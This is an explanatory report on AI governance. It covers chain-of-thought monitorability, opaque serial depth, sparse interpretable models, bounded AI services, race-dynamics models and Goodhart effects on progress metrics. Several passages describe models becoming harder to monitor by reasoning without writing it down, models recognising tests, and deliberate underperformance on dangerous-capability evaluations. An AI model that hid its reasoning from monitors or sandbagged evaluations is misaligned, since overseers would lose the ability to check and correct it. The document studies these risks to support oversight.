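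The main score multiplies two rates: how often the monitor detects the property when it is present, and how often it raises no alarm when the property is absent. A monitor that is right 90 per cent of the time in both cases scores 0.81, and one that always raises an alarm scores zero. Monitors that read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions and answers. Monitorability hardly changed over two large reinforcement learning runs, though OpenAI noted that two runs are not much evidence. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were poor at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, which made the text harder for them to manipulate.

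Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, performed better than earlier models but could be harder to monitor. OpenAI's own documentation, as quoted by The Stack, describes a decrease in the amount of incriminating information in Astra's reasoning. Tomek Korbak, the position paper's first author, who was then working at OpenAI, wrote that he was "deeply worried" by the trend and that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now".

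The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar change when it gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press report, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before solved problems that would take about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, but estimation error is unlikely to explain a nearly sevenfold increase.

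*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), an AISI assessment that drew on 25 expert interviews, concluded that oversight was likely to decline. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some of them faster than AISI had anticipated.

The progress that OpenAI proposes to use for pacing is part of the cause. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without writing their reasoning down, and that some changes to the network's architecture have the same effect. They conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up. *Hillclimbing perplexity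 is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link.

Progress can become easier to measure while the systems become harder to read. A company could publish an accurate perplexity every month, and each improvement would probably mean that its next model could do more work without writing it down. But the link is also useful to regulators, because developers can forecast loss and may therefore be able to forecast how much unwritten work a model will do. Draganover wants every leading company to publish the relationship between the two, as OpenAI has.

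Kaplan worries that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning. OpenAI reported in 2025 that a smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. A limit on loss might therefore preserve some readability. This argument is tentative because Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write.

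### Counting the steps a model can take in private

All of these tests need a finished or nearly finished model. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) proposed a measure that depends only on a model's design. They break a network's calculation into simple operations, each with at most two inputs. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of operations that contains nothing people can read and in which each operation has to wait for the one before.

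Their small worked example has one input, two layers of four neurons and one output:

- In the first layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and replaces any negative result with zero, which takes two steps.
- In the second layer, each neuron does four multiplications at once (one step), adds the four results in pairs (two steps) and replaces negatives with zero (one step).
- The output needs one step of multiplication and two of addition.

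The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the same method gives at most 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The larger network is only about 2.6 times deeper because most of the extra parameters are used in parallel.

In a standard transformer, the count of unreadable steps restarts with each token because people can read the token. If a model passed its internal state back to its first layer for 1,000 rounds without writing a token, the unreadable chain could be about 1,000 times longer, and the measure would make that change easy to detect.

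Whether AI systems that people can read are easier to govern depends heavily on what counts as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma drafts many tokens together and revises them over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that the model's depth is 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma model if nobody can interpret what passes between rounds, and 1.1 times if someone can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that "interpretable" has no precise technical definition.

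Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, try to remove the need for judgement in deciding whether an output is readable. They count an intermediate output as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, and if developers have not since added new symbols or converted the output into another kind of data. An auditor can check this from the design and the training plan before training starts. But they deliberately exclude the effects of ordinary reinforcement learning on the text, so a model's opaque serial depth would stay the same even if training turned its reasoning into gibberish.

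The measures can give very different results, as they did for Astra. Sheffield and colleagues quote Pachocki's statement that the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But AISI's result for unwritten mathematics was nearly seven times as high for Astra as for the earlier models it had tested. *Astra is hard to monitor* notes that Astra uses only a small amount of the recurrent design that adds depth, which leaves part of the change unexplained. Apparently a model can learn to do much more with a similar number of private steps. A cap on depth would prevent a sudden switch to unreadable designs but would miss a gradual decline in readability.

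Measures that are easier to run also have gaps. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to grade reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer). A text could score well on both and still omit the real reason for the model's answer. OpenAI's tests measure something closer to what an overseer wants to know, but a model might recognise them as tests, and a well-behaved model produces little misbehaviour for a monitor to detect.

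Outsiders can partly check how readable an AI system is. Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of OpenAI's test data and the code for its score in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026). Anyone can use these to test a model that shows its full reasoning. For private models, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that independent evaluators verify a company's depth figures by interviewing staff and giving them a way to report false statements. The evaluators would not need to see the design itself. The figures would cover internal prototypes as well as released models, so outsiders might learn of an unreadable design before the company had built products around it.

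### Networks built to be understood

Even a complete and honest chain of thought only describes a model's calculation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to understand the calculation itself. In an ordinary network, nearly every weight (the strength of a connection) is nonzero, so each neuron affects many others and few neurons have a clear meaning.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code, keeping only the largest weights after each training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one in 1,000 weights remained. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest part of the network that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. They call this part a circuit and measure interpretability by counting its connections, since a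 circuit with fewer connections should be easier to understand.

In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit that does this has nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and a later component copies the answer to the end of the text. Across the tasks, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

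A second circuit gave a better test of whether the researchers understood the model. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close the list incorrectly. They were right, and very long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

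The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than ordinary models of comparable ability. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods become three times as efficient, a company using sparse models would be about 1.7 to 2.6 years behind a rival with the same budget. A government might accept that delay, but the estimate assumes that the method works at any size. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, roughly a thousandth of Chinchilla's size. They do not expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones, and they think building a frontier model this way is infeasible.

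Later work has improved the explanations of these models more than it has increased their size. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain many of the nonzero weights individually, which is not true of ordinary models. It tested the 2025 coding model and some small ones.

Outsiders could follow the field's progress by tracking a sparse model's loss, which measures how capable it is, and the size of its circuits. Gao and colleagues plotted the two against each other and found that larger models could improve on both. OpenAI released the weights and code, so anyone can repeat the measurements.

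Circuit size is a weak guide to whether people could oversee a model with real responsibilities. Gao and colleagues say it does not fully capture what people mean by understanding. Interpreting each of their three circuits by hand took about a day of a researcher's time, and they chose those circuits because they seemed simple. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance, and an overseer looking for deception would not have that knowledge. More capable models may also do some things in ways that cannot be described simply.

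Gao and colleagues see more promise in training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with software that translates between them. An overseer could then study one narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, in the more readable sparse model. Two early experiments involved choosing a quotation mark and choosing between a colon and a new line. In both, changing a readable feature in the sparse model shifted the ordinary model's output in the expected direction, though the effect was weaker in one.

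### Systems with deliberate limits

A system might be governable even if nobody understands its components, as long as people know what it can't do. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes thinking of advanced AI as a large collection of services instead of a single mind with its own goals. It defines a service as something that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service, for instance, might be given one document, an hour and a fixed amount of computing, then return the translation and stop.

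Conjecture, an AI company, proposed a related idea called cognitive emulation. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) aims for "predictably boundable systems" as a simpler step than making a very general AI share human aims. Despite the name, the approach does not involve copying a brain. A later description with the same title proposes training models for specific, predictable tasks, combining them as components and using large language models sparingly.

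Inspectors could check such limits fairly easily. For example, they could check a translation service's records to see whether it had used more computing than its allowance or contacted another system. But this would verify compliance and reveal little about progress. The obvious measure of progress is the share of a job, such as accounting or software testing, that the components can do within their limits, and a company could report it.

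Adding up such figures could mislead, because a collection of services may have abilities that none of them has alone. For example, Drexler's services can include AI research. One service might suggest experiments, another write the code and a third analyse the results. Each could stay within strict limits while together they sped up the development of much more powerful AI. A regulator would therefore have to test the whole collection again whenever someone added a service.

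Limits also reduce performance, though it is unclear by how much. A general model can often handle a task that its makers never considered, while a system of narrow components can't do so until someone builds a new component. Limits reduce the work of oversight most when the task is repetitive and the designer knows all the steps. Research and management are much less suited to this approach, and they are where companies stand to gain the most from general agents.

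Outsiders could not easily judge Conjecture's early progress either. The company said it would share little technical detail while others were racing to build powerful general AI. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Cognitive Emulation* objected that the work was so disconnected from other AI research that it would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful. Another liked how different it was from existing approaches.

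### Can developers commit to staying readable?

Competition favours some unreadable designs. If letting a model think without writing makes it faster or more capable, a company that refuses to do so may lose customers to one that does. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki has warned against a race towards models that cannot be monitored. Pachocki also co-wrote the earlier position paper, which recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train.

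A commitment to keep AI systems readable is credible only if companies can bear the added expense and loss of ability, which vary enormously between methods. No commercial developer will voluntarily pay 100 times more for a sparse model. OpenAI's option, a smaller model that reasons for longer, sacrifices much less: it is only slightly less capable, though it needs more computing each time it runs. OpenAI calls this trade-off a "monitorability tax" and says that companies may need to accept it when the stakes are high.

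Training may also make models easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that rewarding models for informative reasoning improved monitorability, even in models where it had already degraded. The paper leaves open whether this gain would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade monitoring. If it does, developers could recover some of the monitorability they lose as pretraining improves, without giving up the better pretraining.

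Rules could make restraint less of a disadvantage by applying it to everyone. Constantin reports that the EU's code of practice already provides for the reporting that the position paper requests, as a filing to the EU's AI Office. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues that AI should not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. Redwood Research makes the less demanding request that companies publish how they trade performance against monitorability and what evidence would persuade them that a new design is safe to use.

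Korbak and colleagues warn against an unconditional promise to preserve written reasoning as it is now. Such a promise would rule out some forms of direct training on the reasoning that might make models much safer while making their text slightly less informative. They also decline to recommend showing the reasoning to all users, because companies might then train models to write reasoning that looks respectable.

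A commitment about design is probably the easiest to keep. A company decides once whether to let its models pass long chains of unwritten thought from step to step, and evaluators can check that decision before training. A company that has not yet built such a model also has no product to withdraw. It is much harder to promise that readability will not decline at all, because much of the decline comes from better pretraining, which every company wants. OpenAI's proposed common limits, which would depend partly on people's ability to monitor AI, face this difficulty. For them to work, companies would have to agree on how much a model may do without writing out its reasoning, then stop improving its pretraining when it reached that level, unless they had found another way to oversee it.

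## Does making progress visible slow a race or speed it up?

Companies can agree to stop at some level of ability only if each can see whether the others have stopped. But a company that sees a rival just ahead may cut corners to overtake it. Economists and political scientists have modelled both effects, and which is stronger depends on how close the rivals are, how much a small lead matters, and whether the rivals can respond to what they see.

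### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the AI works with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster.

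A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. How much a rival's working AI is worth to a losing team depends on *enmity*, which runs from 0 to 1. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2. The leader's capability is 1.5 and the follower's is 1.3. The leader's choice depends on what the teams know:

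- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both take full precautions and there is no risk. Cutting corners would gain a team no more than it would lose by making its own victory more dangerous.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that number. The leader's safety is 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25 per cent.
- If both capabilities are public, the follower drops all precautions and scores 1.3. The leader can then afford a safety level of only 0.2, and the risk is 80 per cent.

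If the follower had been at 0.4, public information would have removed the risk, because the leader could have taken full precautions and still won. But averaged over all possible pairs, the risk is higher with public information (42 per cent) than with private information (33 per cent).

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger, but their formulas give exceptions. With half the enmity and half the maximum capability, the risk is 56 per cent when information is private and 42 per cent when it is public.

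"Racing to the Precipice" suggested that AI research in 2013 was close to the version of its model in which no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. That is no longer true, because developers can now forecast how well a model will predict text before they finish training it. The realistic choice is therefore between each team knowing only its own capability and every team knowing everyone's.

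### How much does a small lead matter?

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They apply the model to two states, and the chance that the first wins is:

**1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))**

The lead is the difference between the two scores, and *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. If two states are equally capable and one gives up half its safety, that state gains a lead of 0.5. This raises its chance of winning from 50 to 62 per cent at *m* = 1 and from 50 to 95 per cent at *m* = 6, so a more decisive race gives it a much stronger reason to cut corners.

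In the main simulation, public information is riskier than private information only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, the benefit of showing weak competitors that they are far behind outweighs the harm of showing close competitors that they are close.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a field matures, which on their account makes openness safest early on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing key results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments were much more confident that investment would produce a bomb.

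With a good metric, developers can predict what more money will buy, which is close to what Emery-Xu and colleagues mean by high decisiveness. The technologies that are easiest to track may therefore be the ones for which public tracking is most dangerous, which is a problem for anyone who prefers technologies with measurable progress. But measurability and decisiveness are only loosely connected, since a company might know exactly how much its next model will improve and still not know whether it will beat its rivals.

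### What if rivals can respond?

In both of these models, each side chooses its safety level once, whereas real companies can slow down, watch their rivals, and speed up again.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time, while safety research advances steadily. Whenever the best AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Each firm can race or keep pace with safety research. A firm that races in secret builds a lead until its rival notices and starts racing too.

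Their formulas show how quickly the rival has to notice. In an example where a racing firm gains one unit of capability a year, safety research advances half a unit. Each unit of capability multiplies the firm's own profits by 3.3 and cuts its rival's by 63 per cent. Firms discount future profits at 30 per cent a year, and disaster occurs at a rate of 20 per cent a year whenever AI is ahead of safety research.

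| Strategy | Value, in years of initial profit |
|---|---|
| Both firms pace themselves | 5.0 |
| Both race openly | 3.3 |
| Race in secret, rival notices after 6 months | 4.2 |
| Race in secret, rival notices after 12 months | 5.2 |

At a disaster rate of 20 per cent, cheating is worthwhile if it stays hidden for more than about eleven months, and at 15 per cent the threshold drops to less than six months. These inputs are invented, but disclosure delays this long do happen. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly nine months before the company published the figures.

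Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay. But if the firms think the risk of disaster is low enough, they will race however well they can see each other.

Faster detection can also backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which a firm that stops cannot start again. If news of a stop travels slowly, both firms may race until disaster. But when the firms trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster news can make each prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection is faster still.

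Knowing that rivals are keeping to a limit therefore does more good than knowing how far along they are. A company needs to know about the limit, but it doesn't need to know that a rival is two months from overtaking it.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials could see little of what was happening inside the country, and many feared the Soviets were pulling far ahead.

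*Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), an intelligence memorandum, contains American agencies' 1960 forecasts. The joint estimate of June 1961 appears in records that the State Department later published. In September, the CIA and the other intelligence agencies replaced the June estimate with the National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

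| Date of estimate | Who made it | Soviet intercontinental launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Air Force | 200 |
| 1960 | CIA | 150 |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 |
| June 1961 | Joint estimate | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | Joint estimate | 10–25 |

Emery-Xu and colleagues put the actual numbers in 1961 at four Soviet missiles and 40 American ones, so the gap favoured the United States.

*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA study by Bird and Bird, credits the intelligence breakthrough to U-2 spy planes and Corona satellites. It reports that the intelligence agencies came to see the missile gap as "merely a product of ignorance". By then the United States had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programmes.

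Better information did not end the build-up. The United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965, four years after the correction. One reason may be that the September estimate still expected the Soviets to have 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963. The Air Force also dissented from that estimate and put the current Soviet number at about 50. Programmes already under way also have contractors, budgets and supporters.

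The case is good evidence that ignorance can drive a build-up, but weak evidence that correcting the mistake later will reverse it. An accurate count would probably have been much more useful in 1957, before the government committed the money.

### Public targets attract effort

Accurate news can also start a race. President Eisenhower had given the speed of the American satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. He then changed his mind, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 without prompting its rivals to race. They chose both cases to illustrate their model, so the cases can't test it.

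AI companies also respond to news of rivals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough.

A prize for meeting a target can draw in far more money than the sponsor offers. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a privately built crewed spacecraft that could reach space twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams together spent more than $100 million before one won in 2004. Public rankings of AI models also attract effort. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. Neither example shows how much of this effort would have gone into the same technology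 anyway.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some idea of how people behave when they can see that they are losing. About 340 people played a repeated game in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves paid more immediately but increased the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied.

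The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no difference. Players' attitudes to risk didn't predict unsafe moves either. When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that an opponent's unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that a player would make one in the next round, and that players who were behind tended to take more risks.

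These later findings need to be tested again, especially the effect of falling behind, which was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The experiment also did not vary what players could see, so it cannot show that hiding the score would have made them play more safely.

### When a measure becomes a limit

Once a government or an agreement attaches consequences to a number that measures progress, people have a reason to change the number as well as react to it.

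The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed a version of this problem in monetary policy in 1975. The amount of money in circulation had been a useful guide to the economy, but such guides tended to become unreliable when governments used them to control it. The usual wording of *Goodhart's law* comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

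David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which this happens in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Each has an example in AI:

- **Regressional.** Choosing the highest score also selects for luck. If a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model and the typical random error is 10 points, the best version will score about 20 points above its true level.
- **Extremal.** A relationship that holds over the usual range fails outside it. Compute predicts loss well when developers balance the size of the network against the amount of text. If they train a tiny network on ever more text, compute keeps rising but the loss levels off.
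- **Causal.** The measure and the goal go together, but changing one does not change the other. Careful companies may publish longer safety reports. Requiring every company to publish a long report would not make the others careful.
- **Adversarial.** Someone with different aims manipulates the measure. If a high score on a biology test brings restrictions, a developer could train its model to get some of the answers wrong.

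The type of error matters because the remedies differ. Repeating a test reduces error from luck, but it doesn't correct for a model that has learned to fail on purpose.

### Substitution

People can also obey a limit honestly and get most of what they wanted in another way. Suppose a company divides a budget of 100 between pretraining, *P*, and reinforcement learning, *R*, and that the ability of its model is:

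**ability = *P*^0.6 × *R*^0.4**

The company does best by spending 60 on pretraining and 40 on reinforcement learning, which gives an ability of 51. If a regulator caps pretraining at 30, the company moves the other 30 to reinforcement learning, and ability falls to 42. Pretraining spending, which the regulator measures, has fallen by half, but ability has fallen by only 18 per cent, and spending on reinforcement learning has risen by 75 per cent. If the company's total budget grows by 43 per cent, it can regain its original ability without breaking the cap.

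How well a cap works depends on how easily one input can replace the other. If the company had to use the two inputs in fixed proportions, the same cap would cut ability by half and give the company no reason to spend more on reinforcement learning. If the inputs were perfect substitutes, the cap would not affect ability.

A cap may also shift effort to something more dangerous than what it limits. Limits on missile launchers left the superpowers free to add warheads, and Kaplan has the same worry about limits on pretraining loss and reinforcement learning. Before setting a cap, a regulator should therefore ask what developers will do more of instead, and start measuring that too.

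### Remedies and their costs

Using several measures makes both gaming and substitution harder. Imagine four tests, each with a 70 per cent chance of detecting a dangerous development and a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm. If their errors are independent, the results depend on how many have to agree:

| Rule for raising the alarm | Chance of detection | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
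| One test used alone | 70% | 10% |
| Any of the four | 99% | 34% |
| At least two of the four | 92% | 5% |

Requiring two tests is better than relying on one in both respects. But the improvement is smaller if both tests miss the same thing, such as a new training method. More tests also cost more to run, and companies can argue for longer about what a mixed result means.

Private reporting could let a regulator see progress without showing it to rivals. Ding models a laboratory that discovers a dangerous ability and can warn the people who would defend against it. A public warning also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is ahead. In Ding's numerical example, the rival speeds up after 61 per cent of public warnings. Adding a confidential channel cuts this to 8 per cent, because advanced laboratories can report privately when a public warning would harm them too much. The channel also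 makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times larger.

A confidential report does less good than a public warning because it reaches fewer defenders. In Ding's example, confidential reporting is still better overall, though how much better depends on the numbers he chose. Simply rewarding laboratories for public warnings can backfire. At the higher of the two rewards he considers, the rival always speeds up and accident risk rises.

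Secrecy makes pacing agreements harder, because companies want proof that their rivals are complying. A trusted body could tell them whether each company was within the agreed limit and nothing more. Outsiders would have to trust the body's judgement, much as they have to trust METR's conclusions about Anthropic when most of the strongest evidence is redacted. A leak could also reveal every company's position at once.

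Random audits make private reports more believable without requiring inspectors to check everything. For a fine to deter cheating, the chance of detection multiplied by the fine must exceed the company's gain from cheating. Under the EU's AI Act, a company with €20 billion in yearly revenue could face a fine of up to €600 million. If it would gain €100 million by cheating, auditors must catch it more than one time in six. If it would gain €1 billion, the fine is too small to deter it however many audits there are, so the regulator needs the power to stop the work. Audits also take up staff time and expose trade secrets.

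Regulators can revise thresholds as methods improve, but frequent revision can penalize companies that disclose their improvements. Soviet factory managers often held back output because a good year led to a higher target the next year. Similarly, a company that reveals how little compute its models need, as Anthropic did, may face a lower threshold as a result, and the next company with an efficient method would then have a reason not to disclose it.

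Officials could reduce that problem by announcing a formula in advance, so that no single company's disclosure changes the threshold. But companies would then also know when the limit would tighten, and could rush to finish a large training run just before it did.
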